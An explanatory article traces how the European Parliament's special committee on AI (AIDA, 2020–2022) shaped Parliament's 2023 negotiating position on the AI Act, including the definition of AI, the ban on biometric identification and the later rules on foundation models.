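# The AIDA Committee's influence on the European Parliament's position on the AI Act

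## The AIDA committee and the people who moved to the AI Act, 2020–2022

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the European Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023 as its position for negotiations with the member states, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. From September 2020 to March 2022, a temporary parliamentary committee, the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), studied AI more broadly. Its chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, became one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and several of his colleagues from the committee also worked on it. AIDA had no power to change the law itself, so any influence it had on Parliament's 2023 text had to come through its members and their arguments.

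### How Parliament makes law, and what a special committee can do

An EU law normally begins with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of member state governments, then amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the two as "on equal footing" for the AI Act. They usually settle their differences in negotiations with the Commission, called trilogues.

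Parliament's standing committees do the detailed work, each in its own field. The lead committee gives the file to a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's text and later negotiates it with the Council. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and negotiate compromises. Members then table amendments, often in large numbers. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 363 amendments to the AI Act under the name of Hahn, a German liberal. The committee votes, then the full Parliament votes, and the result is the mandate for trilogue. Other committees with an interest in the subject can send opinions, each with its own rapporteur.

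Political groups decide who gets these jobs. The groups' coordinators in each committee share out the files in exchange for points, and each group then picks a member for the files it gets. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), minutes from the internal market committee, records an opinion on transport networks going to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) for half a point and one on gas markets going to the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) for a full point.

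A special committee has no part in this process because it receives no legislative proposals to amend. It can write an own-initiative report, a non-binding text in which Parliament states its view. If the plenary adopts the report, it becomes a resolution, which the Commission, the Council and Parliament's own standing committees are free to ignore.

### AIDA's mandate, work and votes

Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, traced the idea of a special committee on AI to Parliament's secretary-general, Klaus Welle, and its former president Antonio Tajani. Welle and Tajani had suggested creating special committees on the big issues of the day and dividing the chairs among the three largest groups. In early 2020 the EPP took the chair of the committee on cancer, S&D that of the committee on disinformation, and the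 liberal group Renew Europe that of the committee on AI, months before Tudorache was elected to it. S&D wanted the AI committee to deal with AI alone, while Renew wanted a broader digital remit.

Parliament approved the committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. Under the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*, its 33 members had three tasks:

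- to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, from jobs and health to defence and e-government;
- to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and what it contributes to business value and growth;
- to analyse the strategies of countries outside the EU.

They were then to give the standing committees an evaluation with common EU objectives and a roadmap for reaching them. The decision also required them to start from a set of Commission papers, including the February 2020 White Paper on AI that preceded the AI Act. AIDA's own contribution is harder to isolate because it began from the Commission's thinking.

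The committee first met on 23 September 2020 and elected Tudorache as chair and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of S&D as first vice-chair, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020). Parliament had set a term of 12 months, but the committee lasted 18. It held hearings and workshops, went on missions and produced six working papers. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) lists the papers: health (February 2021), the Green Deal and external policy (both March), competitiveness (May), and the future of democracy and the labour market (both June). These six subjects became the case studies in the final report.

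Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, was AIDA's rapporteur. His draft, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021, and colleagues had until 16 December to table amendments. Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that progressive groups found the draft too preoccupied with a global race that Europe was losing. Members rewrote much of it, removing both a warning that Europe could become a "digital colony" of China and Voss's calls to reform EU data protection law.

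AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022) shows that every EPP, S&D, Renew and Green member who voted was in favour, as were two members outside any group. Both votes against came from The Left, and the abstentions came from the conservative ECR and the nationalist ID. The committee's mandate ended the next day. On 3 May the plenary adopted the text by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), the official summary of the resolution.

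### Seven months without a lead committee

While AIDA was writing its report, the standing committees were fighting over the AI Act. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and on 8 June the plenary referred it to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). Four other committees objected. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the minutes of an IMCO meeting, sets out their claims:

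- Civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) asked for a joint procedure, in which two committees draft and vote on the text together.
- Legal affairs (JURI) and industry, research and energy (ITRE) each challenged IMCO for the lead.
- Culture and education (CULT) asked for associated status, which gives a committee a stronger say than an ordinary opinion does.

IMCO's chair asked to keep the lead, and negotiations between the committees failed. On 8 October the body that brings together all committee chairs recommended a joint procedure between IMCO and JURI, with only associated status for LIBE. A week later, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the proposal seemed to have rekindled the conflict.

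On 1 December the leaders of the political groups overruled the committee chairs and paired IMCO with LIBE. JURI received a reinforced associated status, with exclusive competence over some parts of the text, such as transparency requirements and human supervision (Table.Media, *AI regulation*, 2022). ITRE and CULT also became associated committees. AIDA's members complained of such disputes over competence in paragraph 126 of their report. Parliament later drew up rules to prevent them, and Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) used the AI Act as its example of the problem.

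The decision of 1 December mattered a good deal for AIDA's later reputation because it opened the seat that Tudorache took. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of S&D who also sat on AIDA, already had the file for IMCO. Madiega's briefing from November 2021 names him as rapporteur, though it describes IMCO's own role as provisional. The joint procedure left him in place and gave LIBE the right to a rapporteur of equal rank. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) confirms that Tudorache held that post by the first joint meeting, on 25 January 2022. If the group leaders had followed the committee chairs' advice in October, the second seat would have gone to someone from JURI. That might well have been Voss, since JURI's coordinators assigned him the committee's opinion on the Act on 10 January 2022, according to its minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokol*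 (2022). AIDA's rapporteur, Voss, would then have helped lead the work on the Act instead of its chair, Tudorache, and the two men had rather different priorities.

### Who worked on both

The table sets AIDA's roll call of 22 March 2022 beside the team that worked on the AI Act.

| Member | Group | AIDA vote, 22 March 2022 | Role on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragoş Tudorache | Renew | For (chair) | Co-rapporteur, LIBE |
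| Brando Benifei | S&D | For | Co-rapporteur, IMCO |
| Axel Voss | EPP | For (rapporteur) | Opinion rapporteur, JURI |
| Eva Maydell | EPP | For | Opinion rapporteur, ITRE |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew | For | Shadow rapporteur |
| Kim Van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | For | Shadow rapporteur |
| Kosma Złotowski | ECR | Abstained | Shadow rapporteur |

Parliament's records confirm each of these roles. The title page of the European Parliament's (2023) report on the AI Act lists Benifei and Tudorache as rapporteurs and Maydell and Voss as rapporteurs for opinions. Madiega lists Hahn, Van Sparrentak and Złotowski as shadow rapporteurs, and all three spoke for their groups when the plenary debated the text in June 2023. An eighth MEP, Susana Solís Pérez of Renew, voted for the AIDA report and was rapporteur for the environment committee's opinion, according to the minutes of a joint IMCO–LIBE hearing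 (European Parliament, 2022). Voss, Benifei, Van Sparrentak and Hahn later became shadow rapporteurs on the 2026 digital omnibus, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

But the team also included MEPs from outside AIDA. Deirdre Clune, the EPP's shadow rapporteur, and Kateřina Konečná, The Left's, appear neither in AIDA's final roll call nor in the attendance list for that day. The same is true of Jaak Madison, whom Parltrack's *1 Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)* records as a shadow rapporteur, and of Marcel Kolaja and Josianne Cutajar, who handled the opinions of the culture and transport committees. This doesn't quite prove that none of them ever sat on AIDA, since a substitute member who missed the last meeting would appear in neither list. Clune's absence is the most significant because she was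 the shadow rapporteur for Parliament's largest group, and the co-rapporteurs needed her for any broad compromise.

### Influence, or the same specialists twice?

All seven members had their AI Act roles before AIDA adopted anything, which does not fit well with the idea that AIDA trained a group of members who then carried its conclusions into the law. Benifei, Hahn, Van Sparrentak and Złotowski had their roles by November 2021, when Voss's draft had only just come out. Maydell got hers in December, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported, and Voss and Tudorache had theirs by late January. For AIDA's last few months, they were doing both jobs at once. On 21 March 2022, IMCO and LIBE held their hearing with outside experts on the AI Act, and AIDA voted on its report the next day.

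Much of the overlap exists simply because few members in any Parliament work seriously on digital policy, and their groups send them to every committee that touches it. Twelve names appear in both AIDA's attendance list for 22 March and the list for the first IMCO–LIBE meeting, which is in the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022). Those members would probably have worked on the AI Act even if AIDA had never existed.

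The AI Act negotiations may also have influenced the AIDA report. According to Bertuzzi, colleagues accused Voss of trying to link the two files, presumably to settle points in a non-binding text that he could cite in the harder negotiation over the AI Act. He got his wording on the risk-based approach and on regulatory sandboxes (schemes for testing AI systems under a regulator's supervision) into the report, but the members left out facial recognition, the main point of dispute. Several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi that the connection between the report and the AI Act should not be exaggerated.

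AIDA could still have influenced the mandate. Eighteen months of hearings could have changed what these members knew and how easily they could agree with one another, which a list of names would not show. The overlap in membership shows that AIDA's ideas could have reached the mandate through these members. Each idea has to be checked separately to see whether it did, and three tests help.

**Did the idea appear in AIDA's work first?** For anything in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the answer is nearly always no, because AIDA had by then produced only three of its six working papers and Voss had not yet presented his draft. The test is more useful for what Parliament added, but even there the dates are close. The co-rapporteurs' first draft on the AI Act (European Parliament, 2022) is dated 20 April 2022, four weeks after AIDA's vote and two weeks before the plenary's. When both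 texts contain the same idea, the order of publication is therefore weak evidence of who had it first.

One test of AIDA's influence is whether an idea was missing from both the Commission's proposal and Parliament's earlier resolutions, since an idea already in either could have reached the mandate without AIDA. This test is demanding because the preamble to the AIDA report alone lists eleven earlier resolutions on AI, robotics or automated decisions, going back to 2017. The Commission cited one of them, the resolution on AI ethics of 20 October 2020, in recital 5 of its proposal, where it said Parliament had "specifically requested" the protection of ethical principles. AIDA was less than a month old when Parliament adopted that resolution. When Parliament amended the recital in 2023, it kept the citation and did not add the AIDA resolution beside it.

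Some of the politicians involved credited AIDA with helping to prepare for the AI Act. In the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, reproduced in full in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Tudorache thanked the group leaders for setting up the special committee "because we are now better prepared as lawmakers". Kumpula-Natri said that AIDA and the EU's data strategy had been "paving the way for balanced regulation". Ibán García del Blanco of S&D listed AIDA's work among the foundations of the Act, after the 2020 ethics resolution, for which he had been rapporteur. None of the three traced a particular rule to AIDA. All of them had sat on the committee, two as chair and first vice-chair, so they were partly praising their own work. Margrethe Vestager, who was not a member of Parliament but the Commission's executive vice-president, called Parliament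 well prepared but did not mention the committee. Voss, who had written AIDA's report, did not mention it either, and used his speech to argue that the AI Act was still too unbalanced.

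## What AIDA recommended and what Parliament's 2023 mandate contained

### From Voss's draft to the adopted report

Voss presented his draft to AIDA on 9 November 2021. He pointed to the money China and the US had already put into AI and told members that without action "we run the risk that EU values will be marginalised", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. He was blunter in the draft itself, where he called the global tech race "a fight for survival for the EU" and warned that Europe could become a digital colony of "China, the US and other states" (paragraph 6). He also placed the EU "on the losing side" (paragraph 101).

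Voss thought Europe was losing the AI race, and his advice on regulation followed from that. He wanted legal safeguards only for a minority of high-risk uses and self-regulation for everything else (paragraph 108). He thought small firms would benefit if the rules did not apply to dealings between businesses (110), and he criticised policymakers who argued for "categorical bans" without enough analysis (61). Left-of-centre groups therefore objected to the light regulation as well as to the claim that Europe was losing.

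Members' amendments were numbered up to at least 1,384, the last in the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), the Swedish edition of one volume of them. Voss had cut many of his recommendations from the draft to meet Parliament's length limit and announced that he would table them again as amendments, so not all of the amendments came from critics. He also put a longer, 55-page version on his own website. The text grew from 165 paragraphs in the official draft to 304 in the adopted report.

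When AIDA debated Axel Voss's draft report on 10 February 2022, less than six weeks before the final vote, members had agreed on only the first chapter and parts of the second, according to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*. Voss listed the remaining disputes, among them data protection and whether to mention China by name. Benifei welcomed the changes to the opening but said much work remained on his group's main concerns. Pernando Barrena of The Left thought the safeguards for democracy were still too weak. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, wanted to leave law enforcement out and let Parliament debate it later.

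The text Parliament adopted differs from the draft in tone and substance. It calls "a priority" what the draft called a fight for survival, and it describes a Europe that has to follow other people's rules instead of a digital colony. S&D and The Left had asked to delete the paragraph on dealings between businesses. AIDA replaced it with one about protecting small firms from dominant ones, based on a Green amendment (136). Voss had wanted to exempt military AI from civilian legislation. The final text still treats military and civilian AI as distinct, but members added demands for strict human control and for talks on a treaty against fully autonomous weapons (287–288, 292). The conclusions no longer include his request for a new digital committee with legislative powers.

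Voss had not changed his mind. In the plenary debate of May 2022, he warned that Europe might accept "the status of digital colonies", according to Science Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). The adopted report was a compromise, and several of its paragraphs are vague because the political groups disagreed about them, so the amendments are often better evidence of what the future negotiators of the AI Act wanted.

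### The mandate beside the report

IMCO and LIBE approved the draft mandate on the AI Act on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), prepared three days earlier, was 351 pages long. The plenary adopted the mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The table sets AIDA's recommendations beside the corresponding articles of the mandate. The last column gives an earlier source for each idea.

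| Subject | AIDA report (paragraphs) | Mandate (articles) | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | 132 | 3(1) | OECD, 2019 |
| Risk judged by use and context | 133–134 | 3(1a), 3(1b), 6(2) | Commission proposal |
| EU-wide enforcement | 127 | 56–58a | Commission proposal; 2017 resolution on robotics |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 129 | 53 | Commission proposal |
| Human rights checks | 138 | 29a | October 2021 resolution on criminal law |
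| Environmental footprint | 181–189 | 4a, 12(2a) | October 2020 resolution on ethics |
| Consulting workers | 203, 228 | 29(5a) | 2002 directive on consulting employees |
| Knowing one is dealing with AI; human review | 227 | 52(1), 29(6a), 68c | Commission proposal; February 2020 resolution |
| Biometric identification | 87–89 | 5(1)(d) | October 2021 resolution on criminal law |

None of the politicians who praised AIDA in June 2023 credited it with a particular rule, so one of the three tests has the same result for every row. The comparison therefore depends on the other two: whether AIDA had the idea before the mandate's drafters did, and whether the idea was new.

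AIDA wanted lawmakers to classify an AI system by its concrete use and by the probability, severity and possible irreversibility of the harm it could cause. The Commission had already built its proposal around uses and listed much the same criteria in Article 7. Parliament's mandate added a condition that AIDA had not asked for. Under Article 6(2), a system in one of the listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, counts as high-risk only if it poses a significant risk of harm. Article 3(1b) measures significance by severity, intensity, probability and duration, which are similar to AIDA's terms.

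Sandboxes were not a new idea either, since the Commission had proposed them in April 2021. They were also uncontroversial, as the Greens and the EPP tabled almost identical paragraphs in favour of them in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). AIDA adopted that language but dropped a phrase about testing "outside the strict application of regulatory rules". The mandate went further than AIDA by requiring every member state to set up at least one sandbox.

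The final AIDA report contains almost nothing on enforcement beyond paragraph 127, a single sentence calling for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU. The text is this short because MEPs disagreed, as their amendments show, over whether to create a board or an agency. In his draft, Voss preferred a European AI Board, in which national authorities would meet, to "a costly new EU Agency". Ibán García del Blanco and other S&D members wanted the agency. Hahn, Ansip and their liberal colleagues "strongly" preferred the board. Tudorache and Benifei, in separate amendments, each removed the comparison with an agency. AIDA kept the opening words of the liberal amendment but left out the choice between a board and an agency.

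In its mandate, Parliament proposed an AI Office, an independent EU body with legal personality and its own secretariat, somewhere between the Commission's proposed board and a full agency. Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI as early as February 2017, so the wish for a central body predates AIDA. Voss had wanted the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity to sit on the board, and both Tudorache and Benifei kept that part of his text when they amended it. The proposal did not reach AIDA's final report, but the mandate gave both agencies non-voting seats on the AI Office's management board, which may reflect the committee's discussions.

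**Fundamental rights.** AIDA asked the EU to "consider mandatory human rights due diligence rules at an early stage of development". The wording goes back to an amendment by Ansip, Tudorache, Hahn and four other liberals. Article 29a of the mandate contains a much more specific duty. Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation has to assess:

- what it will use the system for, where and for how long;
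- whom the system is likely to affect, and how it could affect their fundamental rights;
- what harm it could do to marginalised or vulnerable groups, and to the environment;
- how the organisation will reduce the harm, oversee the system and handle complaints.

An organisation that cannot find a way to reduce the risks must not use the system. This duty falls on the organisations that use AI, whereas AIDA's recommendation was about developers.

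Two amendments that AIDA did not adopt come closer to Article 29a. Benifei and eight S&D colleagues wanted public administrations to carry out an impact assessment before deploying a high-risk system. The Left wanted a fundamental rights assessment before any system reached the market, citing a web page of the digital rights organisation Access Now. Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in criminal law had already called for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before police or courts deploy AI. Both future co-rapporteurs had raised related ideas in AIDA, but the idea came to them from outside the committee.

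**Environment.** Voss's draft included a case study on AI and the Green Deal, which noted that AI systems should be designed to use less energy and fewer resources (27). Only one paragraph of his recommendations dealt with sustainability, calling for climate-neutral digital infrastructure by 2030 and the use of AI against climate change (134). The final report expanded this to 13 paragraphs. Among other things, AIDA called for more environmental impact assessments of AI development and for the evidence needed to measure the footprint of large applications (185). The Commission's proposal left environmental matters to voluntary codes of conduct. Under Article 12(2a) of the mandate, high-risk systems would have to be able to record their energy consumption and allow their resource use to be calculated over their whole life. This is fairly close to what AIDA had asked for, but Parliament's October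 2020 ethics resolution had already proposed assessing high-risk AI for environmental sustainability, so at most the emphasis on measurement came from AIDA.

Worker consultation is probably the best evidence of AIDA's influence among the provisions discussed here. In his draft, Voss expressed concern about surveillance at work but made no recommendation on consultation. In the final report, members wrote that employers should always inform and consult workers before using AI-based devices and practices (203), and that workers' representatives should be able to ask what data an employer collects (228). The Commission's proposal had no such rule. Article 29(5a) of the mandate required employers to consult workers' representatives, "with a view to reaching an agreement", before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

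The order of events is consistent with AIDA having influenced the article, which did not come from the Commission. But the article refers to a 2002 directive that already requires larger employers to consult staff about major changes in how work is organised, and trade unions were lobbying for similar rules in the AI Act. S&D, the Greens and The Left would very likely have listened to the unions even without AIDA.

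AIDA supported consumers' right to know whether they are dealing with an AI agent, so that they could insist on human review of its decisions. Article 52 of the Commission's proposal covered the right to know, and Parliament's mandate strengthened it. The mandate also added a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them (Article 29(6a)) and a right to an explanation (Article 68c). It did not create a general right to human review, although EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Parliament had made nearly the same request as AIDA in February 2020, seven months before the committee first met. It wanted companies to tell consumers how to reach a human with the power to decide, and how to have an automated decision checked and corrected.

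### The definition of AI: the OECD's terms, dropped and restored

The definition of AI determines which software the AI Act covers, so a broader one places obligations on more companies. The Commission proposed to cover software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans, if the developer had used a technique listed in Annex I. That list included machine learning, systems based on logic and encoded knowledge, and statistical methods. Critics feared that the last two would bring in a lot of ordinary software. The Commission had plainly borrowed from the OECD's 2019 definition, which had no list of techniques. The OECD described a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives and operates with varying levels of autonomy.

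Voss wanted full alignment with the OECD, and he wrote in paragraph 107 of his draft that Parliament and the Council "should aim to align" their definition with the OECD's concepts and standards. He argued that this would give the EU an advantage in shaping international rules. Benifei and eight S&D colleagues moved to delete the paragraph, as did the Greens. The Left proposed deleting only the reference to "like-minded democratic countries" and keeping the one to the OECD.

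AIDA kept the paragraph in its final report but weakened it, pointing to the "guiding added value" of taking the OECD's work "as inspiration" (132). In a less visible change, members brought the description of AI closer to the OECD's. Voss's draft had described AI as technologies with human-defined objectives and some autonomy. In paragraph 12 of the final text, members added, in the OECD's own terms, that these were "machine-based systems" engaged in "predictions, recommendations or decision-making".

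Benifei and Tudorache, who led the work on the AI Act, presented their joint draft four weeks after both had voted for the AIDA report. If the report had carried much weight with them, its influence should have shown in the draft. They shared the aim of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI (European Parliament, 2022). AIDA had used that phrase too, but the Commission had made it standard by 2019. They favoured a broad definition of AI.

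Pressure to return to the OECD's definition came mainly from the EPP. Maydell, who had co-signed many of Voss's amendments in AIDA, said in June 2022 that one of her aims was "a concise and internationally recognised definition". The industry committee adopted wording close to the OECD's in its opinion. In autumn 2022, the US government argued in an unofficial paper for a narrower definition in the spirit of the OECD's. Left-of-centre members held out for broader wording until the groups agreed in early March 2023.

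Article 3(1) of the mandate defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and can generate predictions, recommendations or decisions for "explicit or implicit objectives" that influence physical or virtual environments. Parliament deleted the list of techniques in Annex I and asked in recital 6 for close alignment with the work of international organisations.

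The timing is consistent with AIDA having influenced the definition, since Voss proposed the OECD's terms 16 months before the groups agreed on them. His proposal also departed from Parliament's October 2020 ethics resolution, which had defined AI around "intelligent behaviour". But the OECD's text had been public since 2019, and the EPP argued for it both in AIDA and in the negotiations on the Act. The simplest explanation is that the EPP already had a settled preference, secured a diluted version of it in AIDA, saw the co-rapporteurs pass over it, and then won it back in negotiations where its votes were useful. AIDA gave the EPP a parliamentary resolution to cite, but the EPP could have cited the OECD without it.

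### Biometric identification: where the mandate went the other way

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. It is "real-time" if the comparison happens as people walk past. The Commission proposed banning real-time use by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions: searching for victims and missing children, preventing an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes.

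Parliament had taken a stricter position before AIDA produced a draft. In its resolution of 6 October 2021 on criminal law, it called for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. The resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, and the EPP had opposed the strictest passages. The EU's data protection authorities had gone further in June 2021 and recommended a general ban on AI that recognises people in public spaces.

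A month after the resolution, Voss listed it in the preamble to his draft but argued for nearly the opposite. He called biometric recognition "highly appropriate and beneficial" in cases ranging from identifying victims of human trafficking to penalising illegal parking (62). He also wanted police to use real-time facial recognition "in select locations" (151).

Neither side got its way in AIDA, which recommended no ban and no list of exceptions, much as Ansip had suggested in February. A sentence stating that biometric AI could be "intrusive and damaging or beneficial" replaced the list of useful applications (87). Members added a warning about mass surveillance (88) and condemned EU companies that sell biometric systems to authoritarian governments when their use would be illegal in the EU (89). General remarks about AI's value to the police and its potential for misuse replaced the paragraph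 on facial recognition (270–271).

Article 5(1)(d) of the mandate banned real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces. It removed the Commission's three exceptions and applied to everyone, not only to the police. A separate provision allowed analysis of recorded footage only with prior judicial authorisation and in connection with a specific serious crime. Parliament also added bans on some forms of predictive policing and on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The October 2021 resolution had opposed predictive policing based on behavioural data and the use of private facial recognition databases, so it is a much more likely source than AIDA for all of these rules.

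Social scoring is a partial exception. AIDA objected to citizen scoring by public authorities in almost the same words as the October 2021 resolution, but it added "private companies or individuals" (89). The Commission had proposed banning scoring only by public authorities, and the mandate extended the ban to private actors. The data protection authorities had asked for this extension in June 2021, nine months before AIDA's vote.

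Facial recognition remained a party dispute until the end. Before the plenary vote of June 2023, the EPP tabled amendments to restore exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist attacks, and the plenary rejected them. In AIDA, under an EPP rapporteur, the groups had wanted a text that nearly everyone could support, and they lost little by avoiding the subject, but the AI Act needed a rule on it. S&D, the Greens, The Left and most of Renew could pass the ban without the EPP. The EPP was not prepared to vote down the whole mandate over the ban, and the 499 votes in favour could not have been reached without a large part of the group.

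## How rules on general-purpose and foundation models entered the mandate

Article 28b of the mandate placed duties on the developers of foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, regardless of how their customers used the models. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, called this "perhaps the most significant change" from the earlier drafts. The Commission had proposed no such duties, and Parliament's own negotiators had not planned them in spring 2022.

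### The gap in the Commission's proposal

Most duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal depended on a system's intended purpose and fell mainly on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A system was high-risk if it belonged to a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Providers of high-risk systems had to manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

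A large language model fits badly into this scheme. Its developer can sell it without specifying a use, and customers then adapt it to translation, customer service or medical triage. *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation*, a legal analysis of the drafts, concludes that such a system would not have counted as high-risk, since nobody had intended it for a high-risk use. Only the transparency rules in Article 52 would have applied to its output, for example the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

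The heavier duties fell on the company that turned the model into a high-risk product, and that company might be unable to fulfil them. It can test the finished product, but it can't easily vouch for training data another firm collected or document how that firm built the model.

### The Council moves first, 2021–2022

Member states chair the Council in six-month turns, and the chair drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia drafted first and turned the gap into an explicit exemption. Under Article 52a of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November 2021, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital's examples, which include speech recognition,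 video generation, question answering and translation. The rules would apply only once someone used such a system in a high-risk application.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reported on 13 May that the French text deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. These applied some of the provider's duties to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", so a possible high-risk use was now enough. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that national officials discussed the text on 17 May and that it also covered open-source software.

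The Czech government took over the Council presidency in July and kept the French approach. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, with a separate title on general-purpose AI systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* notes. Under Article 4b, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, but only after the Commission had decided in a further legal act how to adapt them. Article 4c exempted providers that had excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

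Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) that including general-purpose AI undermined the risk-based approach. For such AI, it wanted the Act to guarantee only cooperation between suppliers and the companies that build the final product.

The French government had already put general-purpose AI on the EU's agenda more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The ministers voted six days after the release. The text they voted on, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), was dated five days before it.

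### Parliament changes course, 2022–2023

Benifei and Tudorache's draft report of 20 April 2022 took a position between those of the Slovenian and French texts. In their explanatory statement, they refused to exempt any type of AI in advance, "including general purpose AI". But they added no duties for the developers of such systems. The draft allowed a provider that could not comply for objective reasons to agree with its users to share the responsibilities.

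Tudorache explained the position to the two committees on 11 May 2022. He rejected arguments from the Council for excluding certain types of AI. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* reports that he also said companies that make general-purpose systems "need not worry" and would not have to bear any regulatory burden. The two statements are compatible if obligations depend on use, so that a general-purpose system falls within the scope of the Act but its developer has no obligations until someone gives the system a high-risk purpose.

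The draft did cover some generative AI by another route. The co-rapporteurs proposed to treat two kinds of system as high-risk because they could deceive people: deepfakes that impersonate real persons, and "AI authors" that write editorial content. They had thus noticed text generation as a problem seven months before ChatGPT, but they proposed to regulate it by use. The same model would have been high-risk when writing news articles but not when writing computer code. Parliament later dropped this approach. In the mandate, generative AI is not high-risk by default, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) points out, although a particular use can make it so.

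ChatGPT's success changed the debate in Parliament. On 17 April 2023, Tudorache, Benifei and several shadow rapporteurs from the EPP, S&D, the Greens and ECR called on the Commission and US President Joe Biden to organise a world summit on AI, as reported in Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. They wrote that very powerful AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected, and promised to include rules for foundation models in the Act. The political groups then agreed on a text, which IMCO and LIBE approved on 11 May.

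The groups had to decide whether to regulate general-purpose models as such or only their high-risk uses. *Paving the path* says that rules for a technology affect its development more than rules for particular applications do, which is a reason for caution about regulating the models themselves. There are also two good arguments for doing so. A company that builds on a model can't repair faults that arose in training, and people use general chatbots for serious decisions with no specialised product in between. The article's example is a Bolivian judge who used ChatGPT to help assess a case. No company had built or sold a system for use in court, so rules that depend on the provider's intended purpose would not have covered this use.

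### What Article 28b required

Article 3(1c) defined a foundation model as one that is trained on "broad data at scale", designed to produce general outputs, and adaptable to many different tasks. The mandate separately defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can be used in many applications for which it was not specifically designed. In recital 60e, the European Parliament (2023) explained that a single foundation model can be reused in "countless" systems, including both general-purpose systems and those with one specific purpose. ChatGPT, for example, is a system in this sense, and GPT-4 is one of the models behind it.

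Before putting a foundation model on the market, its provider had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under proper data governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
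- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively;
- apply standards for reducing energy use, resource use and waste;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies that would build on the model;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

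Paragraph 4 added three duties for providers of generative AI, meaning foundation models used in systems specifically intended to produce content such as complex text, images, audio or video. Providers had to follow the disclosure rules in Article 52. They also had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against generating content that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright.

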